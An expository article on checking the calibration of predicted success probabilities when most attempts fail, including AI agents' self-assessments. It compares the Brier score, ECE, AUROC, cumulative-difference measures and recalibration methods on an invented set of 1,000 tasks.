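# Checking predicted success probabilities against observed success rates when most attempts fail

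## What does it mean for a predicted chance of success to be correct?

Calibration is how closely a predicted probability matches the success rate among the cases given that probability. If a forecaster says "30 percent" a hundred times and the event happens about thirty times, the forecaster is well calibrated at 30 percent. Meteorologists have compared rain forecasts with rainfall in this way since at least 1920. Machine-learning researchers have applied the idea to classifiers, and recently to AI systems that estimate, before starting a task, how likely they are to finish it.

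Predicted chances of success are hard to check against observed success rates when a system fails at nearly everything it tries. Most of its true chances of success are close to zero, there are few successes to compare the predictions with, and the same forecast can score well on one measure and very badly on another. We need a few definitions to explain these problems.

### Chances, outcomes and rates

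For a system attempting a task that ends in success or failure, the success probability is the chance that one attempt succeeds. The outcome of an attempt is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes the probability from the outcome for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions. In its framework, a second attempt draws a new outcome, but the probability stays the same. The probability depends on both the agent and the grader, so another agent may succeed more often at the same task.

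An evaluator can only estimate a task's success probability, by running the task several times and computing the observed success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. If the success probability is 0.20, five attempts will all fail about a third of the time. The observed success rate is then 0, the same as for a task the system could never do.

The base rate is the share of all attempts, across all tasks, that succeed. If every task gets the same number of attempts, the base rate approaches the mean of the tasks' success probabilities as the number of attempts grows. Very different sets of tasks can have the same base rate. For example, a base rate of 0.04 can come from 1,000 tasks that each have a 0.04 chance of success, or from 40 tasks that always succeed and 960 that always fail.

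A more realistic case lies between those extremes. The example set has 1,000 invented tasks, of which 900 have a success probability of 0.01, 80 have 0.20 and 20 have 0.75. One attempt at each task gives, on average, 9 successes from the first group, 16 from the second and 15 from the third, for a total of 40 and a base rate of 4 percent.

We also need to define an attempt. Agents often work through many steps, and a forecaster can predict the success of one step or of the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows with a counterexample that predictions can be calibrated at each step but not for the whole run, so each level needs its own check. For the example tasks, an attempt is a whole run.

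### Calibration and the reliability diagram

For events with two possible outcomes, Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, give the standard definition of calibration. In the notation of success and failure it reads:

P(success | prediction = s) = s, for every s between 0 and 1.

A predicted chance of success s is correct if a fraction s of all the cases given that prediction succeed. The survey uses an explanation from the UK Met Office. A forecast of an 80 percent chance of rain is correct if it rains on about 80 percent of a long run of days with that forecast. One dry day doesn't make the forecast wrong, because 80 percent is not certainty. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives a numerical example. A prediction of 0.7 for a single case is off by 0.3 if the case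 succeeds and by 0.7 if it fails, so some error is inevitable. But if seven out of ten such cases succeed, the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, and it can be easy to achieve. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70 percent of the time. The model's confidence never varies, so it doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

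Evaluators usually show calibration with a reliability diagram. Predictions rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators sort them into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plot one point per bin, with the predicted probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of success on the vertical axis. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the predictions in that bin were too high, and a point above it means they were too low. Many diagrams also show how many predictions each bin holds, which matters because a point based on only five cases can land far from the diagonal by chance.

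Two old weather records show both kinds of error. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. Rain followed 7 percent of the forecasts below 0.20 and only 50 percent of those at 0.80 or above. Rain was more frequent after higher forecasts, but the forecasts were spread too widely, and Brier remarked that the forecaster should adjust them. Silva Filho and colleagues replotted the other record, a set of 123 forecasts from 1920. Most of its points lie slightly above the diagonal. For example, rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts in the 40–49 percent bin, or 53 percent.

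One detail of drawing matters more than it seems to. Lane recommends placing each point at the mean prediction in its bin instead of at the bin's centre. Suppose a forecaster gives the 900 hardest example tasks their true probability, 0.01. They all land in the bin from 0 to 0.1. A marker at the centre of that bin would sit at 0.05 with a height of 0.01, and a reader would see a fivefold overestimate where there is none. (The same bins go into a one-number summary, the expected calibration error or ECE, which averages the gaps between prediction and frequency and has troubles of its own.)

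### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well predictions rank attempts that are more likely to succeed above those that are less likely to, regardless of how high or low the predictions are overall. The common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. For each possible cut-off, the curve plots the share of successes with predictions above the cut-off against the share of failures with predictions above it.

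Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explain the area under the curve (AUROC) as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, with a tie counting as half. In their radiology example, a reader rated 109 CT images on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal, and the probability that a random abnormal image ranked above a random normal one was 0.893. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

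The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving them all leaves it unchanged. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, therefore warns on its website that the ROC does not measure reliability, and treats it as a companion to the reliability diagram. A forecast with a good ROC but poorly calibrated probabilities may still be useful, because recalibration can correct them.

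*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) contrasts knowing the average error rate with knowing which particular answers are errors. The second description is apt, but the first understates calibration, which requires predicted and observed rates to match at every probability a forecaster uses, not just overall. The paper's figures are more useful. Published AUROC values for telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's simulation, at an AUROC of 0.71, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25 percent to 5 percent meant also withholding 52 percent of the correct ones.

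The level and ranking of predicted probabilities can also improve by very different amounts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports on training an agent to state its confidence at each step in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The success rate per step was 0.057. The agent's mean confidence was 0.475 before training and between 0.082 and 0.163 afterwards, depending on the training method. The paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration error and Brier score to the agent learning the base rate. As evidence of discrimination, it uses AUROC and the success rate on the steps where the agent was most confident. Among the tenth of early steps with the highest confidence, success rose from 0.493 to between 0.56 and 0.66, a real gain but a much smaller change than the drop in mean confidence.

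### One outcome, or the probability behind it

The Brier score takes in level and ranking together. It is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of predictions, sᵢ is a prediction and yᵢ is its outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure. A prediction of 0.2 scores 0.04 if the attempt fails and 0.64 if it succeeds. Brier added the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores are twice the modern ones. His ten sample forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 by the modern formula.

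The formula compares a prediction with one outcome, but often we want to know the success probability itself, for instance to decide how many attempts to give a task. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration, which compares a confidence with the correctness of a single answer, from capability calibration, which compares it with the model's expected accuracy on the question. Expected accuracy is the share of correct answers the model would give if asked the same question infinitely many times.

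A single study can compare predictions with both individual outcomes and success rates. *Blind Spots* (2026) tests small language models on command-line tasks. Each model reads the task and estimates its chance of success five times, and the researchers take the mean. Their Brier score compares this mean estimate with the outcome of every trial. Their measure of overconfidence subtracts each task's observed success rate from the mean estimate, then averages the differences over tasks. These differences can be positive or negative, so an estimate that is too high on one task can cancel one that is too low on another.

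A short identity links the two targets. Write p for a task's success probability, s for a prediction made before the attempt, and y for the outcome. Then

(s − p)² = E[(s − y)²] − p(1 − p).

The left side is the squared error against the success probability. The first term on the right is the expected squared error against one outcome (E stands for the average over possible outcomes), and p(1 − p) is the variance of the outcome. For the proof, note that y is 0 or 1, so y² = y and both average to p, which gives

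E[(s − y)²] = s² − 2sp + p = (s − p)² + p(1 − p).

If a task's success probability is 0.20 and the prediction is 0.30, the squared error against the probability is 0.01. Against the outcome of a single attempt, the squared error is 0.49 when the attempt succeeds, which happens one time in five, and 0.09 when it fails, so it averages 0.17. The difference between 0.17 and 0.01 is 0.16, which equals 0.20 × 0.80. Yang and colleagues prove that the same identity holds when averaged over a set of questions.

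The variance term doesn't contain s, so the expected Brier score is lowest when the prediction equals the success probability. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The variance also cancels when two forecasts are compared, so the difference between their expected squared errors is the same whether they are scored against single outcomes or against the success probabilities. Over the example tasks the variance averages about 0.0255, which is the lowest expected Brier score possible, even for a forecaster who knows every success probability.

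All this assumes that the prediction comes before the attempt. Yang and colleagues also prove that the ideal confidence is p when the target is capability, and either 1 or 0 when the target is a response, depending on whether the response is right. Only a judge who has seen the answer could approach the second ideal. For someone predicting in advance, p is the best available number for either target.

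Their "capability calibration" is also stricter than ordinary calibration. It requires s = p on every task, whereas ordinary calibration requires only that the success rate match the prediction among tasks given the same prediction.

### Five forecasts for the example tasks

Five invented forecasts for the 1,000 example tasks pull these properties apart.

| Forecast | Predictions | Mean prediction | Calibrated? | AUROC |
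|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Each task's true success probability | 0.04 | Yes | 0.863 |
| Constant | 0.04 for every task | 0.04 | Yes | 0.5 |
| Shuffled | The exact forecast's values, dealt out to the tasks at random | 0.04 | No | 0.5 on average |
| Evenly spread | Tasks in the right order, predictions at even spacing from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | No | 0.863 |
| Random | A uniform draw between 0 and 1 for each task | 0.5 | No | 0.5 on average |

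The constant forecast is calibrated, since 4 percent of the tasks with prediction 0.04 succeed. It fails the stricter test of matching each task's success probability, with a mean squared error of 0.0129 against those probabilities. Its expected Brier score is 0.0384, the sum of that error and the outcome variance of 0.0255.

The shuffled forecast has the right average and the right set of values (900 predictions of 0.01, 80 of 0.20 and 20 of 0.75), but the values are assigned to the wrong tasks. About 4 percent of the tasks with a prediction of 0.75 succeed. The averaging method in *Blind Spots* would still put the forecast's overconfidence near zero.

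One attempt at each task gives an expected 40 successes (9 from the 0.01 group, 16 from the 0.20 group and 15 from the 0.75 group) and 960 failures (891, 64 and 5). With ties counted as half, the exact forecast ranks a success above a random failure with probability 0.997 if the success comes from the 0.75 group, 0.961 if it comes from the 0.20 group, and 0.464 if it comes from the 0.01 group, where it ties with most failures. The average of these, weighted by each group's successes, is an AUROC of 0.863. It is below 1 even though the forecast is exact, because nearly a quarter of the successes come from tasks that almost always fail.

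The evenly spread forecast has the same AUROC on average, because it keeps the three groups in the same order and breaks ties within each group arbitrarily. But most of its probabilities are far too high. The 900 hardest tasks get predictions from 0 to 0.9, the next 80 get predictions from 0.9 to 0.98, and the best 20 get predictions above 0.98. In a reliability diagram with ten bins, the observed success rate is 0.01 in each of the first nine bins, including the one for predictions around 0.85. In the last bin, for predictions around 0.95, it is 0.31.

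## How are predictions compared with observed rates when successes are rare?

The coarsest check compares two averages, the mean prediction and the base rate. If every prediction is right, the number of successes varies around the sum of the predictions with a variance of Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). The gap between the two averages then has a standard error of

(1/N) √(Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)).

With one attempt at each of the 1,000 example tasks, the exact forecast implies 40 successes, or a base rate of 0.04. The standard error of the observed rate is about 0.005, so any count from 30 to 50 lies within two standard errors of the forecast. That standard error is an eighth of the base rate, and an evaluator would need about 6,400 attempts to reduce it to a twentieth.

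The check catches gross errors. The evenly spread and random forecasts imply 500 successes where about 40 occur, a gap of 36 standard errors. But the exact, constant and shuffled forecasts all pass, even though the shuffled forecast has its values on the wrong tasks. Detecting that error requires comparing predicted and observed rates within groups of similar predictions.

### Bins, and what rarity does to them

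The expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual way to make that comparison. It uses the bins of a reliability diagram and averages the absolute gaps between mean prediction s̄ and observed frequency ȳ, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − s̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b. *TCE* (Matsubara, Tax and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version, with bins of equal width, and an adaptive version, with the same number of cases in each bin. Researchers usually use 10, 15 or 20 bins, according to *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022), but they don't agree on how many to use or where to put them.

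Over endless attempts, the exact and constant forecasts both have an ECE of 0. The shuffled forecast has 0.054. Whatever it predicts, about 4 percent of the tasks succeed, so the gap is 0.03 for 900 tasks, 0.16 for 80 and 0.71 for 20, and 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.16 + 0.02 × 0.71 = 0.054. The evenly spread forecast has an ECE of 0.460 and the random one 0.462. (Ten equal-width bins would give 0.460 for the random forecast too, because predictions just below 0.04 and just above it cancel inside the first bin.)

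Such cancellation matters much more when successes are rare, because the predictions are close together. Nine tenths of the exact forecast's predictions fall in the first of ten equal-width bins. Suppose a forecaster gives 810 of the 900 hardest tasks a probability of 0.001 and the other 90 a probability of 0.091. These predictions are too low by a factor of ten for the first group and too high by a factor of about nine for the second. The mean prediction across all 900 tasks is still 0.01, so the first bin shows no error. Matsubara and colleagues found the same problem in two real datasets with few positive cases. Most predictions fell in one bin, so the ECE did little more than compare the overall averages.

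Equal-count bins divide the many low predictions among several bins. With ten bins of 100 tasks, the exact forecast's 0.01 predictions fill nine bins, and the example with 0.001 and 0.091 would show an error of 0.014. But the top bin now mixes the 80 tasks at 0.20 with the 20 at 0.75. A forecaster who gave these tasks 0.25 and 0.55, respectively, would match the bin's average of 0.31, so the bin would show no error. Equal-width bins would separate the two values and show that both are wrong.

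Each small bin also provides little evidence. If 100 cases each have a 1 percent chance of success, all of them fail 37 percent of the time. About three of the exact forecast's nine bottom bins would therefore show an observed frequency of 0, and others would show 0.02 or 0.03, even though the forecast is correct.

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages absolute gaps between predicted and observed rates, and near zero a small absolute gap can be a large relative error. If a forecaster predicts 0.002 and the observed frequency is 0.02, the gap is only 0.018, but the forecast is too low by a factor of ten. Matsubara and colleagues showed this problem with simulated data by training a logistic model on data with 1 percent positive cases and testing it on data with no positive cases. Its ECE was 0.0094, lower than the 0.0138 of a well-calibrated model on balanced data.

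The low forecast is a variant of the exact forecast that will be useful for comparing the other measures. It is right about the 100 easier tasks but gives each of the 900 hardest a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01. Anyone relying on it would expect one success per thousand attempts at a hard task, when the actual rate is one per hundred. Its ECE is 0.008.

### The upward bias of binned ECE

With only one outcome per task, the binned ECE is too high on average. Even when a forecast is right, the observed frequency in a bin can fall above or below the prediction by chance, and the ECE counts both differences as error because it takes their absolute value.

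The size of the effect depends on how the tasks are binned. With one attempt per task, the exact forecast scores about 0.007 on average with ten equal-width bins, 0.010 with ten equal-count bins, 0.026 with a hundred bins of ten tasks, and 0.051 with one task per bin. The last score is nearly as high as the shuffled forecast's long-run 0.054, even though every probability in the exact forecast is correct.

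*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows that the plain estimate overstates the binned error by an amount that can differ between models. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) concludes that an evaluator who compares models by ECE may pick the wrong one. In the example tasks, the constant forecast's predictions all fall in one bin, where the noise mostly averages out, and it scores about 0.004. The exact forecast scores 0.007, so an evaluator using ECE would usually prefer the constant forecast.

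The correction is easiest to follow for a squared version of the ECE. In a bin of n cases with success rate r,

E[(ȳ − s̄)²] = (r − s̄)² + r(1 − r)/n.

The last term is noise, which the evaluator estimates from the data as ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(n − 1) and subtracts. This works on average, but with rare successes it gives odd results in any single bin. For example, a bin might hold 100 cases with a correct prediction of 0.01. If none succeeds, the squared gap is 0.0001 and the estimated noise is 0, so nothing is subtracted. If one succeeds, the gap is 0 and the estimated noise is 0.0001, so the estimated squared error is −0.0001. For the absolute version, *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* also subtracts an approximation of the bias, but describes the method as heuristic.

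Simulation is another way to deal with the noise. The evaluator assumes the predicted probabilities are correct, repeatedly simulates outcomes from them, and measures how large an ECE arises by chance. Lane describes a related method, consistency resampling, which draws the outcomes from an estimated calibration curve instead.

None of this reveals errors that cancel out within a bin. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) distinguishes the statistical bias caused by limited data from the binning bias caused by averaging within bins. Narrower bins reduce the binning bias but increase the statistical bias. With about 40 successes to divide among the bins, it is hard to keep both biases small.

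### Cumulative differences

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, do without bins. The evaluator sorts the cases from the lowest prediction to the highest and keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction:

C_k = (1/N) Σ (yⱼ − sⱼ), summed over the k lowest predictions.

A plot of C_k against k/N is roughly flat if the forecast is calibrated. Where it climbs, successes are more frequent than predicted, and where it falls they are less frequent. The slope over any stretch is the average error on that stretch. Two numbers summarise the plot, its largest distance from zero and its range from highest to lowest point. (The first is also known as a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, but it is a different thing from the distance of that name between two distributions.)

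How far the plot should stray from zero by chance is known in advance. Its last point is the gap between the base rate and the mean prediction, so that point has the same standard error as the comparison of averages. For a calibrated forecast on a large sample, Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues give the plot's expected largest distance from zero as 1.25 of these standard errors and its expected range as 1.60.

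For the shuffled forecast, the running total rises to 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027 over the 900 predictions of 0.01, because 4 percent of those tasks succeed. It then falls back to zero over the predictions of 0.20 and 0.75, which are far too high. The peak is about five standard errors at 1,000 attempts, so a single pass through the tasks is normally enough to show that the forecast is miscalibrated, even though it matches the base rate perfectly.

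Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues object to binning because the choice of bins is arbitrary, and an analyst can use it to fudge the result, deliberately or not. They also object that wide bins blur real variation, while narrow ones let in noise. More data doesn't remove the noise if the bins keep shrinking so that each holds a limited number of cases. They prove that the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecast then stays above some fixed positive value, while the cumulative measures go to zero. Their proofs use a version of ECE that weights bins by width instead of by number of cases. That version is a poor fit for rare successes, because the crowded first bin would count for only a tenth of the total. But the ordinary version has the same noise, as the one-task-per-bin score of 0.051 above shows.

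The cumulative measures can also miss a large error on the hardest tasks. For the low forecast, the running total reaches 0.008 after the 900 hardest tasks. That is 1.9 standard errors, and chance alone gives 1.25 on average, so few evaluators would raise an alarm. About 95 percent of the variance comes from the 100 easier tasks, and this hides a tenfold error on the other 900. If the standard error is computed from the 900 hardest tasks alone, the same discrepancy is 8.5 standard errors.

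Weighting the cases can achieve much the same thing without splitting the data. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a "proportional" version of the cumulative measure, introduced by earlier researchers, that weights each case by one over its prediction. With these weights, the low forecast's error on the full set is again about 8.5 standard errors. For low base rates, the paper also suggests weighting each success by one over the base rate and each failure by 1, to put more emphasis on false positives. This second scheme needs care because its weights depend on the outcome. Even a correct forecast's weighted errors no longer average zero, and the exact forecast would end at about 0.31.

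### Testing each prediction

Matsubara and colleagues designed the test-based calibration error (TCE) for predictions that cluster near 0 or 1. For every prediction, the evaluator runs a binomial test of whether the outcomes in its bin could plausibly have come from that probability. The TCE is the percentage of predictions that the test rejects. It ranges from 0 to 100 at any base rate, and if every predicted probability were correct, it would equal the test's false-alarm rate.

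In the simulation with the logistic model, the well-calibrated model on balanced data had a TCE of 7 percent. The model trained at a 1 percent success rate and tested at 2 percent had a TCE of 92 percent, although the two models had almost the same ECE (0.0138 and 0.0139). On a real dataset of web pages, four of the five models had an ECE below 0.01 but a TCE between 40 and 71 percent. The two measures can also favor different models. On the abalone dataset, a random forest ranked first by ECE, with 0.0127, but its TCE was 34 percent, compared with 4 percent for a neural network.

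However, a rejection rate depends on both the size of the errors and the amount of data. Matsubara and colleagues let each bin hold between a twentieth and a fifth of the cases, which for the example tasks means at most 200. Suppose the 200 hardest tasks share a bin, and the low forecast gives them all 0.001. A test at the 5 percent level would reject that figure after two or more successes, but not after one or none. If the true rate were 0.01, ten times the forecast, about 40 percent of such bins would have one success or none, and the test would miss the error. With a large enough sample, as Lane points out, a test will reject almost any model, because real data never match a theoretical distribution perfectly. The TCE is therefore best read alongside a measure of how large the errors are.

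### Fitting a recalibration curve

Forecasters often correct miscalibrated predictions by fitting a curve that maps each prediction to a better one. Kängsepp and colleagues use the same curves to measure miscalibration. They fit a curve to the test outcomes and take the average distance between the original predictions and the fitted ones. The ECE is a special case in which the curve consists of separate pieces, one per bin, each with a slope of 1. In their experiments, smoother curves typically came closer than binned diagrams to the true relation between predictions and success rates.

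Logistic recalibration is the simplest. It fits a straight line on the scale of log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b · log(s/(1 − s))

A calibrated forecast has an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. With the slope at 1, a negative intercept means the predicted odds were all too high by the same factor. A slope between 0 and 1 means the predictions were too extreme, and a slope of 0 means they had no relation to the outcomes. The long-run values for the five forecasts are below.

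| Forecast | ECE | Largest cumulative difference | The same in standard errors | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, if the slope is set to 1 | None: predictions never vary |
| Shuffled | 0.054 | 0.027 | 5 | −3.2 | 0 |
| Evenly spread | 0.460 | 0.460 | 36 | −4.5 | About 1 |
| Random | 0.462 | 0.460 | 36 | −3.2 | 0 |

The evenly spread and random forecasts have almost the same ECE and cumulative difference, but their slopes are clearly different. Dividing the evenly spread forecast's odds by about 90 corrects it, turning a prediction of 0.5 into 0.011. The only correction for the random forecast is to replace every prediction with the base rate, which is the effect of a slope of 0 and an intercept of −3.2.

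The low forecast's slope, about 0.65, also shows that it is miscalibrated. With one attempt per task, the exact forecast's slope has a standard error of about 0.10, so a slope of 0.65 would stand out. The fitted curve has only two parameters, few enough to estimate from 40 successes, but the true relation may not be a straight line in log-odds. For the evenly spread forecast, the curve gives a success rate of 0.06 at a prediction of 0.85, where the true rate is 0.01.

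Isotonic regression assumes only that higher predictions never go with lower success rates. It sorts the cases by prediction and starts with each case as its own block. Whenever a block has a higher success rate than the next one up, the method merges the two, and it stops when the rates never fall as the predictions rise. The resulting step function has the lowest Brier score on the data of any that never decreases. Guy and colleagues found isotonic regression a strong baseline. When they predicted whether households in Orange County, California, owned a tablet computer, it cut the range of the cumulative differences from 0.041 to 0.014, about what chance would produce. Logistic recalibration raised the range to 0.26.

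When successes are rare, isotonic regression can give many cases a probability that is too low, because it assigns 0 to every case ranked below the lowest-ranked success. In the evenly spread forecast, about a hundred tasks on average rank below that success, and all of them would get a 0 when their true chance is 0.01. Matsubara and colleagues build the TCE's bins with isotonic regression but set minimum and maximum bin sizes, partly because the unmodified method can produce very small or very large bins.

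### Distance to the nearest calibrated forecast

The ECE without bins can also jump when predictions barely change. If exactly 40 of the 1,000 example tasks succeed, the constant forecast of 0.04 has an error of 0. If each prediction is then changed by a different amount smaller than a millionth, no two predictions are equal, so each is compared only with its own outcome and the error rises to 0.077.

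The distance to calibration avoids such jumps. It is the smallest average change to the predictions that would make the forecast calibrated. For the nearly constant forecast, it is less than a millionth. For the shuffled forecast, it is at most 0.054, because moving every prediction to 0.04 would calibrate it. For the evenly spread forecast, it is about 0.46, because the forecast's mean is 0.5 and a calibrated forecast must have a mean of 0.04.

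Finding the nearest calibrated forecast takes a lot of computation, but Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that two bins are enough to approximate the distance to it. The evaluator splits the predictions into two bins at a random boundary between 0 and 1. Within each bin, the evaluator sums prediction minus outcome and takes the absolute value, then adds the two values and divides by the number of cases. The average of this result over all boundaries is within a factor of three of a standard, computable version of the distance. For the shuffled forecast, the average is 0.026.

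Hartline and colleagues are mainly concerned with whether a calibration measure is truthful, meaning that, like a proper score, it is lowest on average for a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. They prove that earlier calibration measures, including the distance to calibration, are not truthful, because replacing all the predictions in any set with their average never raises the measured error, whatever the outcomes, and often lowers it. This is why the constant forecast scored 0.004 and the exact forecast 0.007.

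Their remedy is to square the two sums instead of taking absolute values:

ATB = average over boundaries q of (1/N²) [(Σ_{s<q} (s − y))² + (Σ_{s≥q} (s − y))²]

Like the Brier score, the averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) has an expected value that is the sum of the error against the true probabilities and an outcome variance. For ATB, this variance is (1/N²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Unlike the Brier score, the ATB of a calibrated forecast shrinks to zero as the sample grows.

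The difference in reward is tiny. If the evaluator draws 1,000 fresh tasks in the same proportions as the example set, the expected ATB is about 0.000025 for the exact forecast, 0.000038 for the constant forecast and 0.0005 for the shuffled forecast. The truthful forecaster scores best, but a measure of calibration still barely reflects how much the constant forecast leaves out.

### Separate errors for successes and failures

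When outcomes are rare, some researchers compute the error separately for positive and negative cases. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, did this for models that predict 25 medical conditions in intensive-care patients from health records, chest X-rays or both. Each condition was present in between 6 and 45 percent of the training cases.

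For MedFuse, a model that combines patient records and X-rays, the overall expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 2.1 percentage points. The error was 49.2 points among patients who had the condition and 8.9 among those who didn't. With anywhere from 5 to 50 bins, the first figure stayed between 49 and 50 and the second stayed close to 9. Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that the low overall figure hides severe miscalibration on the rarer class.

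Much of this pattern would appear even in a perfectly calibrated forecast. When only successes are scored, the observed frequency is always 1, so any prediction below 1 counts as an error. The exact forecast for the example tasks would score 0.64 on the successes and 0.03 on the failures. If the mean prediction equals the base rate, the total shortfall on successes equals the total excess on failures, so the average error on successes is the average error on failures multiplied by the ratio of failures to successes. For upper respiratory disease, which 6.3 percent of the training patients had, that ratio is 14.9. The records-only model's average errors were 91.9 points for patients with the disease and 6.2 points for those without it, a ratio of 14.8.

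For the rarest conditions, then, a large error on positive cases mostly means that the model could not pick out the patients who had the condition, which is a serious failure of discrimination rather than calibration. Consistent with this, when the researchers gave rare positive cases more weight in training, MedFuse's error on positives fell from 49.2 to 8.4 points, but its overall ECE rose from 2.1 to 4.9.

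### What a low ECE leaves out

The constant forecast has an ECE of zero even though it predicts 0.04 both for tasks that succeed 75% of the time and for tasks that succeed 1% of the time. An evaluator can detect this by using other information about the tasks to split them into subgroups. Guy and colleagues measure calibration within many subgroups, scale each result by its expected noise, and report the worst. If the 20 example tasks with the highest success rates were also the shortest, a subgroup of short tasks would have a predicted rate of 0.04 and an observed rate near 0.75. Without such a feature, no calibration check can distinguish the constant forecast from the exact one.

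When the base rate is low, even an uninformative forecast scores close to perfect. *MIRROR* (2026), a study of AI for reading radiology images, reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.018 and a Brier score of 0.045, averaged over labels that are mostly rare. Always predicting each label's base rate would have given a Brier score only 0.0019 worse.

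## What does a good score show when failure is the usual result?

A forecaster who predicts 0 for every example task scores 0 on each failure and 1 on each success, so the expected Brier score equals the base rate, 0.040. Predicting 0.04 every time gives an expected score of 0.0384, and the exact forecast gives 0.0255, the lowest possible. All three look excellent compared with the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time.

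If a fraction b of attempts succeed, always predicting zero gets a Brier score of b, and always predicting b gets b − b². The difference is only b², or 0.0001 when one attempt in a hundred succeeds. For this reason, *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict when language models will succeed, notes that the scale of the Brier score depends on the language model's success rate.

The effect can make flawed predictions of a rare outcome score better than perfect predictions of a more common one. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) simulated outcomes from two models fitted to American health-survey data, in which 7 percent of people had osteoporosis and 26 percent smoked. Perfect predictions of smoking had a median Brier score of 0.168. Osteoporosis predictions that were 0.1 too high for everyone scored 0.064, which looks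 far better because lower scores are better. Predicting a 7 percent chance of osteoporosis for everyone would have scored about 0.065.

### Why the true probability scores best

The Brier score is still proper, so a forecaster can't expect to improve it by misreporting. It is also strictly proper, which means that no other prediction does as well on average as the true success probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back at least to 1952, when the statistician I. J. Good proposed the other common strictly proper score, the logarithmic score:

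Logarithmic score = −ln s after a success, −ln(1 − s) after a failure.

Lower is again better, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the success probability is p, the expected Brier score changes with s at a slope of 2(s − p). The expected logarithmic score is

−p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s), with slope (s − p) / (s(1 − s)).

Both slopes are negative when s is below p and positive when s is above p, so both expected scores are lowest at s = p. They differ in how steeply they rise as s moves away from p, and the logarithmic score rises much faster near zero.

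Some familiar measures lack this property, which is a serious defect when successes are rare. The mean absolute error |s − y| has an expected value of p + s(1 − 2p), which is lowest at s = 0 whenever p is below 0.5. On the example tasks, the always-zero forecast has a mean absolute error of 0.040 and the exact forecast has 0.051, so a forecast that uses no information about the tasks gets the better score.

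Accuracy, a milder case, measures only whether a prediction falls on the right side of 0.5. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) classes it as proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to any two predictions on the same side. The exact forecast would be right on 97 percent of attempts, and so would the low forecast, which gives the hardest tasks 0.001 instead of 0.01. The always-zero forecast would be right on 96 percent.

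### Splitting the Brier score

A mediocre Brier score can come from calibrated predictions that never vary, or from predictions that vary but don't match which tasks succeed. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a decomposition of the score that separates these two cases. *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes it as the first of its kind.

Group the attempts by prediction, and let f be the share of successes among attempts with prediction s. Within a group, the average squared error is (s − f)² + f(1 − f), by the same algebra that linked single outcomes to success probabilities. The mean of f over all attempts is the base rate b, so the mean of f(1 − f) is b(1 − b) minus the variance of f. Putting these together gives

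Brier score = mean of (s − f)² − mean of (f − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is the calibration error, which is similar to the ECE but uses squared differences. The second is the resolution, which measures how much success rates differ between groups and lowers the score. The third is the overall variance of the outcomes, which no forecast can change.

For the example tasks, the outcome variance is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Of this, 0.0255 remains for a forecaster who knows every success probability. The other 0.9 × 0.03² + 0.08 × 0.16² + 0.02 × 0.71² = 0.0129 comes from differences between tasks, and it is the maximum expected resolution of any forecast made in advance.

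| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.0129 | 0.0255 | +0.34 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0 |
| Always zero | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.0400 | −0.04 |
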